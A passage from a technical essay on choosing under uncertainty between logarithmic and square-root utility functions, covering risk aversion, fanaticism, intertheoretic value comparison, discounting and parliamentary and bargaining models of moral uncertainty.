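$$\rho(x)=-\frac{x\,W''(x)}{W'(x)}=\frac{\frac{1-q}{x}\times1+\frac{q}{\sqrt{x}}\times\frac12}{\frac{1-q}{x}+\frac{q}{\sqrt{x}}}=\frac{(1-q)+\frac12q\sqrt{x}}{(1-q)+q\sqrt{x}}.$$

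This is a weighted average of 1 and ½, where the weight on each view is her credence in it multiplied by its marginal utility, the value it gives to one more unit. *Generalised Means of Simple Utility Functions with Risk Aversion* (Conniffe, 2007) derives the formula for a weighted sum of any number of risk-averse functions. It traces the study of such sums to *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (Pratt, 1964), which showed that if aversion to gambles of a fixed size falls with wealth under each of two utility functions, it also falls under their sum.

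With a credence of 1% in the square-root view, the formula gives these values:

| Holding | Weight on the square-root view | Relative risk aversion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.995 |
| 100 | 9% | 0.954 |
| $10^4$ | 50% | 0.749 |
| $10^6$ | 91% | 0.545 |
| $10^8$ | 99% | 0.505 |

Her credence in the square-root view is 1% in every row, but marginal utility falls more slowly on that view, so its weight increases as her holding grows. The two views carry equal weight at 9,801 units. Conniffe shows more generally that the relative risk aversion of a sum of utility functions always falls as the holding grows if each function has constant relative risk aversion and the constants differ.

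To avoid a small proportional gamble, a person with relative risk aversion $\rho$ would, by Pratt's approximation, give up a fraction of her holding equal to $\rho$ times half the gamble's variance. For a coin toss that adds or removes 10% of her holding, this is about 0.5% when she has 1 unit and about 0.25% when she has $10^8$.

The thresholds for large gambles follow the same order. Reading notes on Pratt's article, *[Paper Note] Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (2024), list several conditions that he proved equivalent. If one function is at least as risk-averse as another at every level of wealth, it also gives a gain at higher wealth a smaller value relative to a gain at lower wealth. For a prize of $R = 10^6$, the step from 10 to $R$ is worth 5 times the step from 1 to 10 on the log view, 13.5 times on $W$ and 461 times on the square-root view. The break-even chance is $1/(1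 + \text{ratio})$, which gives the 17%, 6.9% and 0.22% in the earlier table. Because $\rho$ lies between ½ and 1, the uncertain person's threshold always lies between the other two.

Investment mathematicians regularly use mixtures of this kind. Fouque and Hu (2016), in *Asymptotic Optimal Strategy for Portfolio Optimization in a Slowly Varying Stochastic Environment*, give the equivalent formula for a sum of two power functions. They show that the less curved function determines the risk aversion of a very rich investor and the more curved function that of a very poor one. They use the sum partly because it lets risk aversion vary with wealth, as empirical studies suggest it does. In the standard model they start from, an investor close to the end of her investment period holds an amount of stock proportional to her wealth divided by $\rho$. With $W$ as her utility function, she would therefore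 invest almost twice as large a fraction of her wealth in stocks at a wealth of $10^8$ as at a wealth of 1.

In *Power mixture forward performance processes*, Avanesyan and Sircar (2020) interpret the same kind of sum as the joint utility of several people, such as a couple who share an investment account. The weights might reflect how much each person contributed. Suppose a couple gave a weight of 99 to a partner with logarithmic utility and 1 to a partner with square-root utility. Once the account held $10^8$ units, they would invest it almost exactly as the second partner wished. The first partner could reasonably ask to renegotiate the weights. The uncertain person has no such reason to change hers, because becoming richer gives her no evidence against the square-root view.

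### Averaging amounts instead of utilities

Some economists avoid adding the utilities. De Gennaro Aquino, Desmettre and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium investment under dynamic preference uncertainty*, argue that utilities from different functions are on scales that cannot be compared. They instead find a gamble's certainty equivalent under each function, which is the sure amount exactly as good as the gamble, and average these amounts, either directly or after applying a further function to them. The investor in their model knows how risk-averse she is now but not how risk-averse she will be when she uses the money. An earlier model by Desmettre and Steffensen is closer to the present case because it treats risk aversion as fixed but unknown.

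Taking a credence-weighted average of certainty equivalents makes the long shot more attractive than taking the weighted sum of utilities does. A 1% chance of 8.3 million is equivalent to a sure 1.17 units on the log view and a sure 884 on the square-root view. With a credence of 1% in the square-root view, the average is 10, so she is indifferent between the long shot and the sure tenfold gain. Under the weighted sum of utilities, the prize would have to be 114 million. If she instead averages the logarithms of the two sure amounts, the prize she needs rises to about $10^{52}$. The choice of what to average therefore matters as much as the choice of common scale did, and it also needs to be justified.

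De Gennaro Aquino and colleagues point out that the method also makes the investor's preferences inconsistent over time, so a plan that looks best today may not be the one she would choose halfway through. They therefore look for a strategy that she would have no reason to depart from at any later moment. A person who maximises the expectation of the weighted sum $W$ doesn't face this problem, as long as her credences stay the same, because she uses a single utility function throughout.

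### When the chance shrinks as the prize grows

So far the chance of winning has stayed fixed while the prize grew, but in practice larger prizes usually come with smaller chances. When the chance $p$ is small, someone with a 1% credence in the square-root view favours the long shot over the sure tenfold gain if $R$ is above about $13{,}500/p^2$. If the chance becomes ten times smaller, the prize must therefore become a hundred times as large to compensate.

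Suppose the chance falls as the prize $R$ rises, so that their product is always 10,000. At $R=10^6$ the chance is 1%, and someone certain of the square-root view takes the gamble. Beyond a prize of about 21 million, where the chance is about one in 2,000, she prefers the sure tenfold gain. The person with a 1% credence in that view switches to the sure gain at a much smaller prize, about 70,000, where the chance is 14%.

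The same point applies to the St. Petersburg game. Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* describes a moral version, in which a donor tosses a coin until it lands tails. The donor will pay to inoculate one child if the first tails comes on the first toss, two if it comes on the second, four if it comes on the third, and so on, doubling with each extra toss. The alternative is to inoculate ten children for certain. The expected number of children inoculated under the gamble is infinite, yet on the log view the gamble is only as good as inoculating 2 children for certain, and on the square-root view about 2.9. Both views favour the sure ten, so no division of credence between them could make the gamble the better option.

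If the prizes quadruple instead of doubling, the gamble is worth a sure 4 children on the log view. On the square-root view, every possible length of the game adds the same amount to the expected value, so it is now infinite. Any credence above zero in the square-root view then makes the gamble better than any sure number of children. This is the most extreme result the weighted sum produces for these two functions, and it requires prizes without an upper limit.

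Philosophers call it fanaticism to rank an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough good above any sure modest good. The log view is already fanatical, because the logarithm has no upper limit. But at a chance of one in a million it requires a prize of $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$, far more than the $10^{120}$ bits Dai assigned to the whole universe. A 1% credence in the square-root view lowers the required prize to about $1.3\times10^{16}$, which is small enough that it could exist.

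### Making the choice more than once

Zhao discusses the logarithm and the square root as ways of being cautious about moral value, and sets aside uncertainty about which moral theory is right. He argues that such caution makes little difference over a long series of decisions. He says that everyone except the extraordinarily risk-averse would prefer a policy of always choosing the option with the highest expected value, and that each decision should fit the series one prefers.

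When gains add up, the point also holds on the log view. Suppose someone starts with 1 unit and faces a thousand independent choices, each between a sure gain of 9 units and a 1% chance of gaining 9,999. If she faced only one of these choices, she should take the sure 9 on either view. Over the whole series, always taking the sure gain leaves her with 9,001 units, which has a logarithm of 9.1. Always taking the long shot gives an expected logarithm of about 11.5, since she will usually win around ten times.

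In the series, each long shot becomes worth taking because the other choices would make her rich enough to bear losing another 9 units. Simply combining bad gambles doesn't have this effect. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1987), in *Proper Risk Aversion*, study utility functions on which one undesirable gamble can never make a second, independent one desirable. Power functions and the logarithm have this property, and so do weighted sums of them.

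The case in this section is different because its gains multiply. Suppose she must commit to the same option for three rounds, with $R=10^6$, and each win multiplies whatever she then holds. On the log view, the expected utility gains from each round add up, so playing safe is better for any number of rounds. On the square-root view, the long shot is better even in a single round. With a 1% credence in the square-root view, she should play safe if there are one or two rounds, but over three rounds the long shot has an expected $W$ of 26.9, against 7.5 for playing safe. About three quarters of the 26.9 comes from the one-in-a-million chance that she wins all three rounds and ends up with $10^{18}$ units.

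Zhao's argument is not very reassuring here. In his examples, repetition helps because a good total is very likely over many independent results. In the three-round case, she still has a 97% chance of winning nothing, and repetition favours the long shot only because it creates a larger, less probable prize.

### Losses near zero

The log view has most of the influence when a holding is close to zero, because $2(\sqrt{x}-1)$ never falls below −2, while $\ln x$ falls without limit. A small credence in the log view can therefore stop someone from risking nearly everything, even if she is almost sure that the square-root view is right.

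A coin toss either multiplies a holding of 1 unit by five or reduces it to one millionth of a unit. On the square-root view, the toss has an expected value of $\tfrac12(2.472)+\tfrac12(-1.998)\approx0.24$, so it is better than keeping the 1 unit. On the log view, its expected value is $\tfrac12(1.609)+\tfrac12(-13.816)\approx-6.10$. The credence-weighted average favours refusing the toss when credence in the log view is above about 3.7%, so a person who is 95% confident in the square-root view and 5% confident in the log view should refuse.

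If losing had left her with nothing, any positive credence in the log view would have been enough for her to refuse, however large the prize.

The protection is weaker than this suggests when a loss leaves something, because the logarithm falls slowly. For a person with a 1% credence in the square-root view, dividing a holding of one unit by $10^{10}$ lowers $W$ by about 23, while multiplying it by $10^{10}$ raises $W$ by about 2,023. Suppose she is again offered the 1% chance of $10^{10}$, but losing would now take most of what she has. She should still choose it over the sure tenfold gain unless losing would leave her with less than about a hundred-millionth of a unit. If the prize is $10^{12}$, she should choose it even if losing would leave her with $10^{-87}$ of a unit.

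Maximizing the same weighted sum can therefore require a person to avoid every risk of complete ruin but accept a 99% risk of near-ruin for a large enough prize. Her caution in practice depends on whether "losing everything" leaves her with nothing or with very little. With money it may leave her with very little, since most people who lose their savings can still earn or borrow something, but someone who gambles with a good like her remaining years of life could be left with none.

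### When the long shot wins

The result for a starting holding of 1 extends to other holdings. Let $h$ be what she has at the start, counted in units such that the two functions have equal slopes at 1. The safe option multiplies it by $s$, and the long shot multiplies it by $R$ with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves it alone. The long shot is better when

$$2q\sqrt{h}\,\bigl[p(\sqrt{R}-1)-(\sqrt{s}-1)\bigr]>(1-q)\bigl[\ln s-p\ln R\bigr].$$

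The long shot must first be better on the square-root view alone. The bracket on the left has to be positive unless the log view already favours the long shot, and by Pratt's comparison the log view never favours it when the square-root view favours the safe option. With $p=0.01$ and $s=10$, the prize must be above 47,000. Below that, the long shot is not better, whatever the credence in the square-root view or the starting holding.

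Above it, a larger starting holding has the same effect as a higher credence in the square-root view. Someone who starts with 10,000 units and has a 1% credence in that view should choose as if she had started with 1 unit and a credence of just over 50%. Her threshold prize is about 106,000 times her holding, compared with 114 million times for someone with the same 1% credence who starts with 1 unit. The factor $\sqrt{h}$ is also why a 1% credence had almost as much effect as certainty in the 2010 problem.

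## The same problem on three different scales

In the example of the sure tenfold gain, the two functions had equal slopes at the person's starting holding. In the 2010 problem, Dai did not set the slopes equal at any point. He added the logarithm of a number of bits to its square root. One commenter asked which affine transformations of the two functions (which multipliers and added constants) should count.

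The commenter's transformation scores each outcome by the fraction of achievable utility a person gets. She might use it to protect herself from Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth her wallet. It shrinks utilities on the square-root view much more than on the log view, which changes the answer to Dai's problem.

### Three scales, two answers

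Everything else stays as Dai had it, including the lottery for the universe and the 1% credence in the square-root view. The first scale is Dai's own. The second multiplies the square-root function by about $4.5\times10^{-34}$, so that one more bit is worth the same on both views when she holds her initial share of the solar system. The third divides each function by its value for the whole universe, so that both run from 0 for nothing (again, a single bit on the log view) to 1 for everything.

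| Scale | Holding at which one more bit is worth the same on both views | B's lead on the log view | A's lead on the square-root view | Break-even credence in the square-root view | Choice at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain functions of the number of bits | 4 bits | 13.7 | $2\times10^{45}$ | $7\times10^{-45}$ | A |
| Slopes matched at her initial share | $2\times10^{67}$ bits | 13.7 | $9\times10^{11}$ | $1.5\times10^{-11}$ | A |
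| 0 for nothing, 1 for the universe | $5\times10^{115}$ bits | 0.05 | $2\times10^{-15}$ | $1-4\times10^{-14}$ | B |

On the third scale, she should choose B unless her credence in the square-root view is within about $4\times10^{-14}$ of 1. Project A raises the chance of a singleton by 0.00001, and no outcome is worth more than 1, so A gains at most 0.00001 on either view. A larger universe wouldn't increase A's gain on the square-root view, which would still be $2\times10^{-15}$ with a million times as much negentropy.

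The first scale looks like the absence of a choice, but it depends on the unit in which Dai measured negentropy. For any positive $c$,

$$\ln(cx)=\ln c+\ln x,\qquad \sqrt{cx}=\sqrt{c}\,\sqrt{x}.$$

Changing the unit therefore adds the same constant to the logarithm of every holding, which doesn't affect her choice. But it multiplies every square root, and A's lead, by the same factor. Physicists usually measure entropy in joules per kelvin, and one bit is about $10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin. If Dai had used that unit, every logarithm would have been lower by 53, with no effect on B's lead, and every square root would have been about 300 billion times smaller. The break-even credence would have been $2\times10^{-33}$ instead of $7\times10^{-45}$. A would still win, but a change of physical unit shouldn't affect how seriously anyone takes a view about value.

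The second column of the table describes each scale without units. Adding a plain logarithm to a plain square root of bits amounts to assuming that the two views agree about the value of one more bit to someone who holds 4 bits. With a credence of 1%, the projects tie if the views instead agree at a holding of about $9\times10^{84}$ bits. She should choose A if they agree at a smaller holding and B if they agree at a larger one.

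The scale also matters in less extreme cases. When the slopes were matched at the starting holding, a 1% chance of a ten-billion-fold gain beat a sure tenfold gain if the credence in the square-root view was above 0.1%. If both functions instead run from 0 at the starting holding to 1 at the top prize, that credence has to be above 90% for the long shot to be preferred.

### Looking for a point of agreement

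Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparisons, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord devote two chapters to it in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). One suggestion they discuss, from Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli, is to find two options whose difference in value is the same on both theories and use that difference as the common unit.

Comparing value across theories sometimes works well. Suppose two versions of utilitarianism agree completely about humans, but only one gives weight to animals. The obvious comparison uses their shared view of humans to set the unit, so saving a human life is equally valuable on both.

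The common part is much harder to identify when one of the utility functions is curved. In one of MacAskill and colleagues' examples, a utilitarian adds up years of life, while a prioritarian, who gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off, adds up the square roots of people's lifetimes. A drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years each, and both theories agree that saving the two of them is twice as good as saving one. If both women are 16, saving one is worth 25 − 16 = 9 to the utilitarian and 5 − 4 = 1 to the prioritarian. Equating these values makes one prioritarian unit equal to nine utilitarian units. If they are 64, the utilitarian value is still 9 but the prioritarian value is only about 0.54, so the exchange rate is about 17 (the book rounds it to 18). The shared ratio therefore doesn't determine a single exchange rate.

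The log and square-root views have the same difficulty. At a holding of $x$ bits, a small gain that adds one unit of log utility adds $\sqrt{x}/2$ units of square-root utility. The exchange rate is 1 at 4 bits and about $2\times10^{33}$ at her initial share. Economists often write both functions as cases of one formula, $(x^a-1)/a$, which gives the square root when $a=\tfrac12$ and approaches the logarithm as $a$ approaches zero. This shared formula doesn't settle how to compare the two views, although it can seem to. Every function in the family has a slope of 1 at $x=1$, so the formula matches them at a holding of one unit, and the comparison depends on which unit is used.

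Hedden's example of total and average happiness has the same structure. He in effect matched the two scales in a world with one person, so the total determined the result at almost any credence. Matching them in a world of $10^{100}$ people instead makes the average determine the answer to almost every real question about population.

MacAskill and colleagues don't think that letting one theory dominate counts against a comparison. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Until someone had done the calculations, that possibility dominated any estimate of whether to go ahead, but nobody concluded that the end of the world would be less bad than it seemed. If a decision matters more on one view, the sum should reflect that. This reply is convincing where there is independent reason to accept the comparison,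 as in Teller's case, where everyone knew what was at stake if he was right. But in Dai's problem, a factor of 300 billion in A's lead comes from using bits instead of joules per kelvin.

### Equal ranges and equal variances

If the views share no unit, one can try to give them equal influence. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. The commenter's suggestion applies the same idea to every holding up to the whole universe. The range of holdings needs an upper limit because the logarithm and the square root both grow without bound.

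Lockhart defended his rule as fair competition between theories. Sepielli objected that it is arbitrary, because one could just as well equate the distance between the best option and the average one. MacAskill and colleagues add that equal ranges don't produce equal influence. In their example, Sophie has 1% credence in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong and nearly all wrong acts are about equally bad. She has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from 10 billion lives of agony to 10 billion lives saved. With equal ranges, a lie is as bad on the first theory as the 10 billion lives of agony are on the second, so Sophie mustn't lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family.

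In Dai's problem, equal ranges favour the log view for a similar reason. Her initial share of the solar system is worth 0.56 on the log view and $4.5\times10^{-27}$ on the square-root view. Almost all of the square-root function's range comes from holdings nearly as large as the universe, so that view has practically no influence on a choice about anything smaller.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord proposed equalising variance instead. Variance is the average squared distance of a theory's values from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. One subtracts each theory's mean from its values and divides by its standard deviation, as statisticians do when they compare marks from two different exams. MacAskill and colleagues give two arguments that this is what equal influence amounts to:

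- A theory that values all options equally never affects a decision. If one plots each theory as a point, with one coordinate for its value for each option, these indifferent theories form a straight line. The distance from any other theory to that line is proportional to its standard deviation, so equal variance puts all theories equally far from having no influence.
- Suppose one doesn't yet know how one's credence will be divided, and a theory then gains a tiny amount of it. The decision should improve, by that theory's own standard, by the same expected amount whichever theory gained. Cotton-Barratt proved that only equal variance achieves this, if one uses the same scale to make the decision and to measure the improvement.

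However, variance depends on how one counts options. In the book's example, two theories each have a variance of 54 over four options. Splitting one option into two identical halves raises the variances to 59.2 and 66.2, so the theories no longer have equal influence. The remedy is a measure, which gives each option a size, so that the two halves together count as much as the original option. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that there is a principled way to choose a measure.

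The doubt is serious in the present case. Treat each possible holding as an option that provides it for certain, and compare three measures:

| How the measure weights holdings | Break-even credence in the square-root view | Choice at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Every bit equally, up to the universe | $1-6\times10^{-16}$ | B |
| Every tenfold increase equally, up to the universe | $1-2\times10^{-13}$ | B |
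| Every tenfold increase equally, up to the solar system | $3\times10^{-9}$ | A |

Moving only about $6\times10^{-33}$ of the last measure's weight to owning the universe would make B the better choice again. The square root of $10^{120}$ is so large that almost any weight on it determines the variance. Equal variance can therefore support either project, depending on how large a share of "all possible options" consists of owning the universe, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would bear on that share.

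MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to calculate the variance over only those options that the person actually has, partly because nobody could do it for all conceivable ones. With two options, though, this removes the size of the stakes altogether. If the measure gives option A a weight of $m$ and option B a weight of $1-m$, the standard deviation on any view is

$$\sqrt{m(1-m)}\;\bigl|U(A)-U(B)\bigr|.$$

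Dividing by it makes the gap between the two options the same on every view. Equal ranges do this directly, by setting each gap to 1. Only her credences then affect how much each view counts, so with two views she follows the likelier one, and the break-even credence is 50%. This is My Favourite Theory again, which ignores the stakes, so she should choose B in Dai's problem and would still do so if A's lead on the square-root view were $10^{1{,}000}$ times larger. With more than two views, she takes the option that ranks higher on views that together have more than half her credence.

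The book's answer would be that the method is only for theories that really can't be compared, and that it makes no sense to say one such theory has more at stake than another. This is consistent, but a person may feel sure that A matters enormously if the square-root view is right, without being able to say how much, and the method discards that judgement too.

An option that nobody would choose can also reverse the result. Suppose she could throw away her share of the solar system, keeping one bit and her chance in the singleton's lottery. On the log view this would be a disaster, so adding the option stretches that view's range from 13.7 to 167 and shrinks B's lead over A to about 8% of the range. On the square-root view the option changes almost nothing. The break-even credence in the square-root view falls from 50% to about 8%, whether the ranges or the variances are equalised. Someone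 with a credence of 20% in that view would choose B from the original pair, but A once she could also throw her share away. MacAskill and colleagues accept that their method has this feature but aren't sure how damaging it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that equalising ranges separately for each decision can also lead to a series of choices that is worse on every theory than another available series.

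### Uncertainty about the scale itself

MacAskill and colleagues reserve these methods for theories that can't be compared, and think many theories can be. They point out that two theories can rank everything identically and still differ in how much is at stake. In one example, Sophie believes that everyone's welfare matters but that her family's matters more, and then comes to think that everyone's matters equally. She may have decided that family ties add nothing, so her family matters less than she thought, or that she should regard everyone as family, so strangers matter more. Both views rank everything the same way, but it would be fitting for her to feel a loss in the first case and a new sense of connection in the second.

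They explain this by analogy with mass. Many philosophers think everything in the universe could have been twice as massive, with every comparison between objects unchanged. If value is like this, there are absolute amounts of it, and "the square-root view" is a family of theories that differ in how much value they assign. A person who doesn't know which member is right can divide her credence among them. Some are clearly less plausible than others. It would be strange, for example, to give much credence to a prioritarianism on which a year of healthy life for someone in a rich country is worth a million times what it is worth on utilitarianism.

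But in Dai's problem, averaging over scales can favour either option, depending on which view she rescales. Suppose she keeps the logarithm fixed and divides her 1% credence in the square-root view equally among the three scales in the first table. The plain-bits version adds about $7\times10^{42}$ in favour of A, against 13.5 for B, and the other versions hardly matter. A would win even if that version had only $10^{-40}$ of her credence in the square-root view. Now suppose she keeps the square root fixed and divides her credence in the log view equally among the same three scales. The equal-ranges version multiplies the logarithm by $3.6\times10^{57}$, and B wins by about $10^{58}$ to $10^{43}$. She gives the same three exchange rates equal credence both times, but each result comes from the scale most favourable to the view whose size she left uncertain.

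Jennifer Rose Carr's article "Normative Uncertainty without Theories" (2020) tries to avoid comparisons between theories by not using theories at all. A person instead divides her credence among narrower hypotheses, for instance about how much value an option has, and maximises expected value over those. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, replies that comparisons of value also need justification when they aren't between theories, so Carr's method still has to justify the comparisons it makes. He thinks there is a way to apply the method, however.

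Curvature illustrates his objection well. The person in Dai's problem could ignore utility functions and ask how many times as valuable owning the universe would be as owning her initial share. If a single bit counts as zero, her answer is 1.8 with a credence of 99% and $2\times10^{26}$ with a credence of 1%, which averages about $2\times10^{24}$. She could also ask what fraction of the universe's value her initial share has. The answers are then 0.56 and $4.5\times10^{-27}$, and the average is 0.555, which makes the universe 1.8 times as valuable as her share. Both questions are about particular outcomes, and neither refers to a theory. To choose between them, she has to decide whether she is surer of the share's value or the universe's, which is the comparison she was trying to avoid.

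### The same reversal in discounting

Economists met this pattern when asking how to value benefits in the distant future. Suppose a project costs \$1 now and returns \$1,000 in 200 years, and the interest rate over the whole period is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. With continuous compounding, the return is worth \$135 today at 1% and less than a tenth of a cent at 7%. The average is about \$68, so the project seems well worth its cost. In 1998 Martin Weitzman used averages of present values like this to argue that one should discount the far future at the lowest rate one thinks possible.

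In 2004 Christian Gollier pointed out that one can average future values instead. Invested at the market rate, the dollar would grow to about \$7 at 1% and about \$1.2 million at 7%. The average is about \$600,000, and the project returns only \$1,000, so by this method one should reject it. The highest possible rate dominates the average at long horizons. In this example, averaging present values gives an effective rate of about 1.35%, and averaging future values gives about 6.65%.

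Averaging present values treats a dollar today as worth the same whichever discount rate is correct, while averaging future values does so for a dollar in 200 years. In Dai's problem, matching the two utility functions at a modest holding makes the square root dominate, and matching them at the universe makes the logarithm dominate.

Gollier and Weitzman published a joint solution in 2010. People who face different interest rates save and consume different amounts, so an extra dollar adds different amounts to their welfare. Weighting each possibility by this amount makes the two methods agree, and the effective rate then falls over time towards the lowest possible one. The economists could reconcile the methods by converting dollars into welfare, which was what they cared about. A person who is unsure between two utility functions cannot convert their units into utility in the same way, because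 her uncertainty is about utility itself.

### One person's own values

A person choosing for herself may still be better placed than someone comparing utilitarianism with Kant's ethics, partly because the case for giving each hypothesis equal influence is weaker. It would be unfair to ignore one citizen's preferences because another's were more intense, but as MacAskill and colleagues say, one can't treat a theory unfairly. An egoist need only weigh hypotheses about her own good by their probability and what would be at stake if they were true.

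She can also compare the strength of her own concerns over time. People often say that they used to think something mildly wrong and now find it outrageous, and others understand what they mean. So she could ask herself Sophie's question. If she became convinced of the square-root view, would she think that her ordinary comforts mattered less than she had supposed, or that owning the universe mattered more? The first answer supports using the 0-to-1 scale, and the second supports matching the views at a holding she knows.

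The second seems much more natural. Everything she knows about how value grows comes from amounts that people actually have, and both functions must fit that experience to deserve any credence. She is unsure how to extend them to amounts that nobody has ever had. A human body gives off heat at roughly 100 watts, which over eighty years comes to about $10^{32}$ bits of entropy. If the functions agree on the value of one more bit to someone who holds that much, the break-even credence in Dai's problem is about $3\times10^{-29}$, and A wins easily. For B to win at a credence of 1%, the functions would have to disagree on the value of small gains at every holding below about $10^{53}$ lifetimes' worth, where they would first agree.

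The scale from 0 to 1 also has an odd consequence, because its upper end depends on how much negentropy the universe holds. If astronomers found that the universe held a hundred times as much, the square-root view would lose about nine tenths of its weight relative to the log view in all of her decisions, including those about her pension.

Neither of her utility functions has an upper limit. This rules out defending that scale on the grounds that she knows how good it would be to have everything she could want and is unsure only how quickly she would approach that level.

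Riedener's argument left her to fix the scale by her own judgements about mixed cases, such as the credence at which A and B would tie. Ross has suggested that such judgements make comparisons between theories true. MacAskill and colleagues think the comparisons explain the judgements instead. For example, someone who gives away part of her income because she is 20% confident that she has a strong duty to do so is relying on a prior idea of how strong that duty would be. Ross's suggestion is also hard to apply to Dai's problem, since few people have any opinion about whether their break-even credence is nearer to $10^{-11}$ or $10^{-29}$.

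They don't need one if their credence is 1%, because A wins at both figures. In smaller decisions the exact point of agreement can matter a lot. When the choice was between a sure tenfold gain and a 1% chance of a hundred-million-fold gain, the break-even credence was 1.1% with the slopes matched at the starting holding of 1 unit, but it rises to 1.5% if they are matched at 2 units. A person with a credence of 1.2% in the square-root view should therefore take the long shot on the first scale and the safe option on the second, and her experience of small gains is probably not precise enough for her to know which scale is right.

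## The same choice put to an internal parliament

Bostrom's 2009 proposal doesn't require an exchange rate between the views. The undecided person imagines delegates for each view, in numbers proportional to her credence in it. The delegates bargain for one another's support on various issues and then vote, and she does what they decide. While they bargain, they believe that each option will win with a probability equal to its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to make concessions. In fact the option with the most votes always wins, so she never has to act on a less popular option chosen by chance.

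Bostrom called the parliament a metaphor that left much unresolved. In his example, a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism might give part of her income to research on preventing human extinction and otherwise live selfishly. Hanson's alternative, ordinary expected utility, needs a utility function for every theory, and another commenter said that any theory can be written as one. Bostrom replied that a Kantian ban on lying might then have to assign lying infinite negative utility, so that a credence of 0.01% in the ban would outweigh every view with finite values. Dai's problem contains no infinite utilities, but A's lead of $2\times10^{45}$ on the square-root view outweighs B's lead of 13.7 on the log view in much the same way.

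### Voting and drawing lots

With 100 delegates, majority rule selects B in Dai's problem by 99 votes to 1. Ord rejected this rule in his reply to Dai because, with two theories, a majority vote always follows the more probable one. A participant in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 LessWrong discussion, made the same complaint about single decisions, where a theory that is only slightly more probable wins outright, however much the decision matters under the other theory.

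Ord said he would prefer a random dictator, in which one randomly chosen delegate decides alone. B then has a 99% chance and A has 1%. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, recommend a related method, proportional chances voting. The delegates can make deals before they vote, and each option then wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. When A and B are the only options, the delegates have no deal to make, because anything that raises A's chance makes the outcome worse for the log delegates, so the odds stay at 99 to 1. Newberry and Ord keep Bostrom's device of letting the delegates believe in the lottery while the option with the most votes wins, so the person would do B.

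A third option can change this. In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 count only human welfare and want the pie, which she would enjoy most. Another 30 also count pigs but not clams, 10 count all animals, and 20 hold that eating pork is always wrong. Sixty delegates strongly oppose the pie and ten strongly oppose the clams, but nobody strongly opposes the curry. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would probably settle on the curry, although few of them rank it first.

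A commenter on Bostrom's post noticed a weakness in his device, which is that delegates who believe in the lottery have no reason to concentrate their votes. Suppose the person in Dai's problem divides her 99% credence equally among 110 functions, each favouring a slightly different version of Project B. If these delegates care little which version wins, they will all vote for their own. Each version then gets 0.9% of the votes, while the square-root delegates give A 1%, so A wins although 99% of the parliament wanted some form of B. Actually drawing lots would avoid this result, but she would have to accept a 1% chance of doing A.

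### Bargaining over the odds

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the vote with a formula from the mathematician John Nash. They fix a disagreement point, which is the outcome if bargaining fails. For every possible agreement, they take each view's gain over that point, raise it to the power of the person's credence in the view, and multiply the results. The agreement with the largest product is the Nash bargaining solution.

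An agreement can be a lottery. Let $\lambda$ be the probability of doing A, and suppose that if bargaining fails, each view gets the project it likes less. The log view then gains $13.7(1-\lambda)$ and the square-root view gains $2\times10^{45}\lambda$, so the product is

$$\bigl[13.7(1-\lambda)\bigr]^{0.99}\times\bigl[2\times10^{45}\lambda\bigr]^{0.01}.$$

The largest product has the largest logarithm, which is

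$$0.99\ln(1-\lambda)+0.01\ln\lambda+\text{a constant}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.99/(1-\lambda)=0.01/\lambda$, so $\lambda=0.01$. She should do B with 99% probability, the same as under a random dictator. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that the two methods give the same probabilities whenever there are two views, two options and this disagreement point. Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, uses the random dictator's lottery as the disagreement point. With two options, no other lottery is better for one view without being worse for the other, so the parties keep that lottery.

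Both leads, 13.7 and $2\times10^{45}$, are part of the constant. Measuring negentropy in joules per kelvin instead of bits, or multiplying either function by any positive number, changes the constant but not $\lambda$. Voting and drawing lots don't need a common scale either, because they use only the order in which each view ranks the options. To trade, each delegate only has to compare gains and losses on a single view, so no delegate has to compare a log unit with a square-root unit.

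The size of A's lead therefore doesn't affect the result. If A were better by only $10^{-100}$ on the square-root view, she should still do A with a probability of 1%. But Greaves notes that if all outcomes are exactly equal in value on some view, its gain is always zero. The product is then zero for every option, and the method gives almost no guidance. One could leave such a view out, but then a completely flat utility function would have no influence, while an almost flat one would still have its full share of influence.

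The choice of disagreement point matters more than these results suggest. If failure means that she works on neither project, $\lambda$ is still almost exactly 1%. If it instead means that she throws away her share of the solar system and keeps one bit, the log view has far more to lose, which weakens its delegates' position and raises A's chance to 12%. Bargaining would select A outright only if failure were about 1,360 log units worse than A, but the whole distance from one bit to owning the universe is only 276. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prefer a disagreement point that ignores options worse than some alternative on every view, so that being able to throw her share away wouldn't affect her decision.

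Bargaining produces a more distinctive result if she can divide her time. Suppose A's effect and B's increase in wealth are both proportional to the hours she spends on them. Halving her time on B would still multiply her wealth by 500,000, which reduces B's benefit by only 0.7 log units out of 13.8. With the first disagreement point, the Nash solution is to spend about 12% of her time on A. This loses less than 1% of B's benefit on the log view and achieves 12% of A's benefit on the square-root view. Under the weighted sum with Dai's units, she should spend all her time on A.

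### Buying one decision with others

Bostrom designed the parliament to deal with many issues, so that delegates with little power could win the few they cared about most. Ord applied this to Dai's problem and said the square-root delegate would offer to give way in most future votes to win this one.

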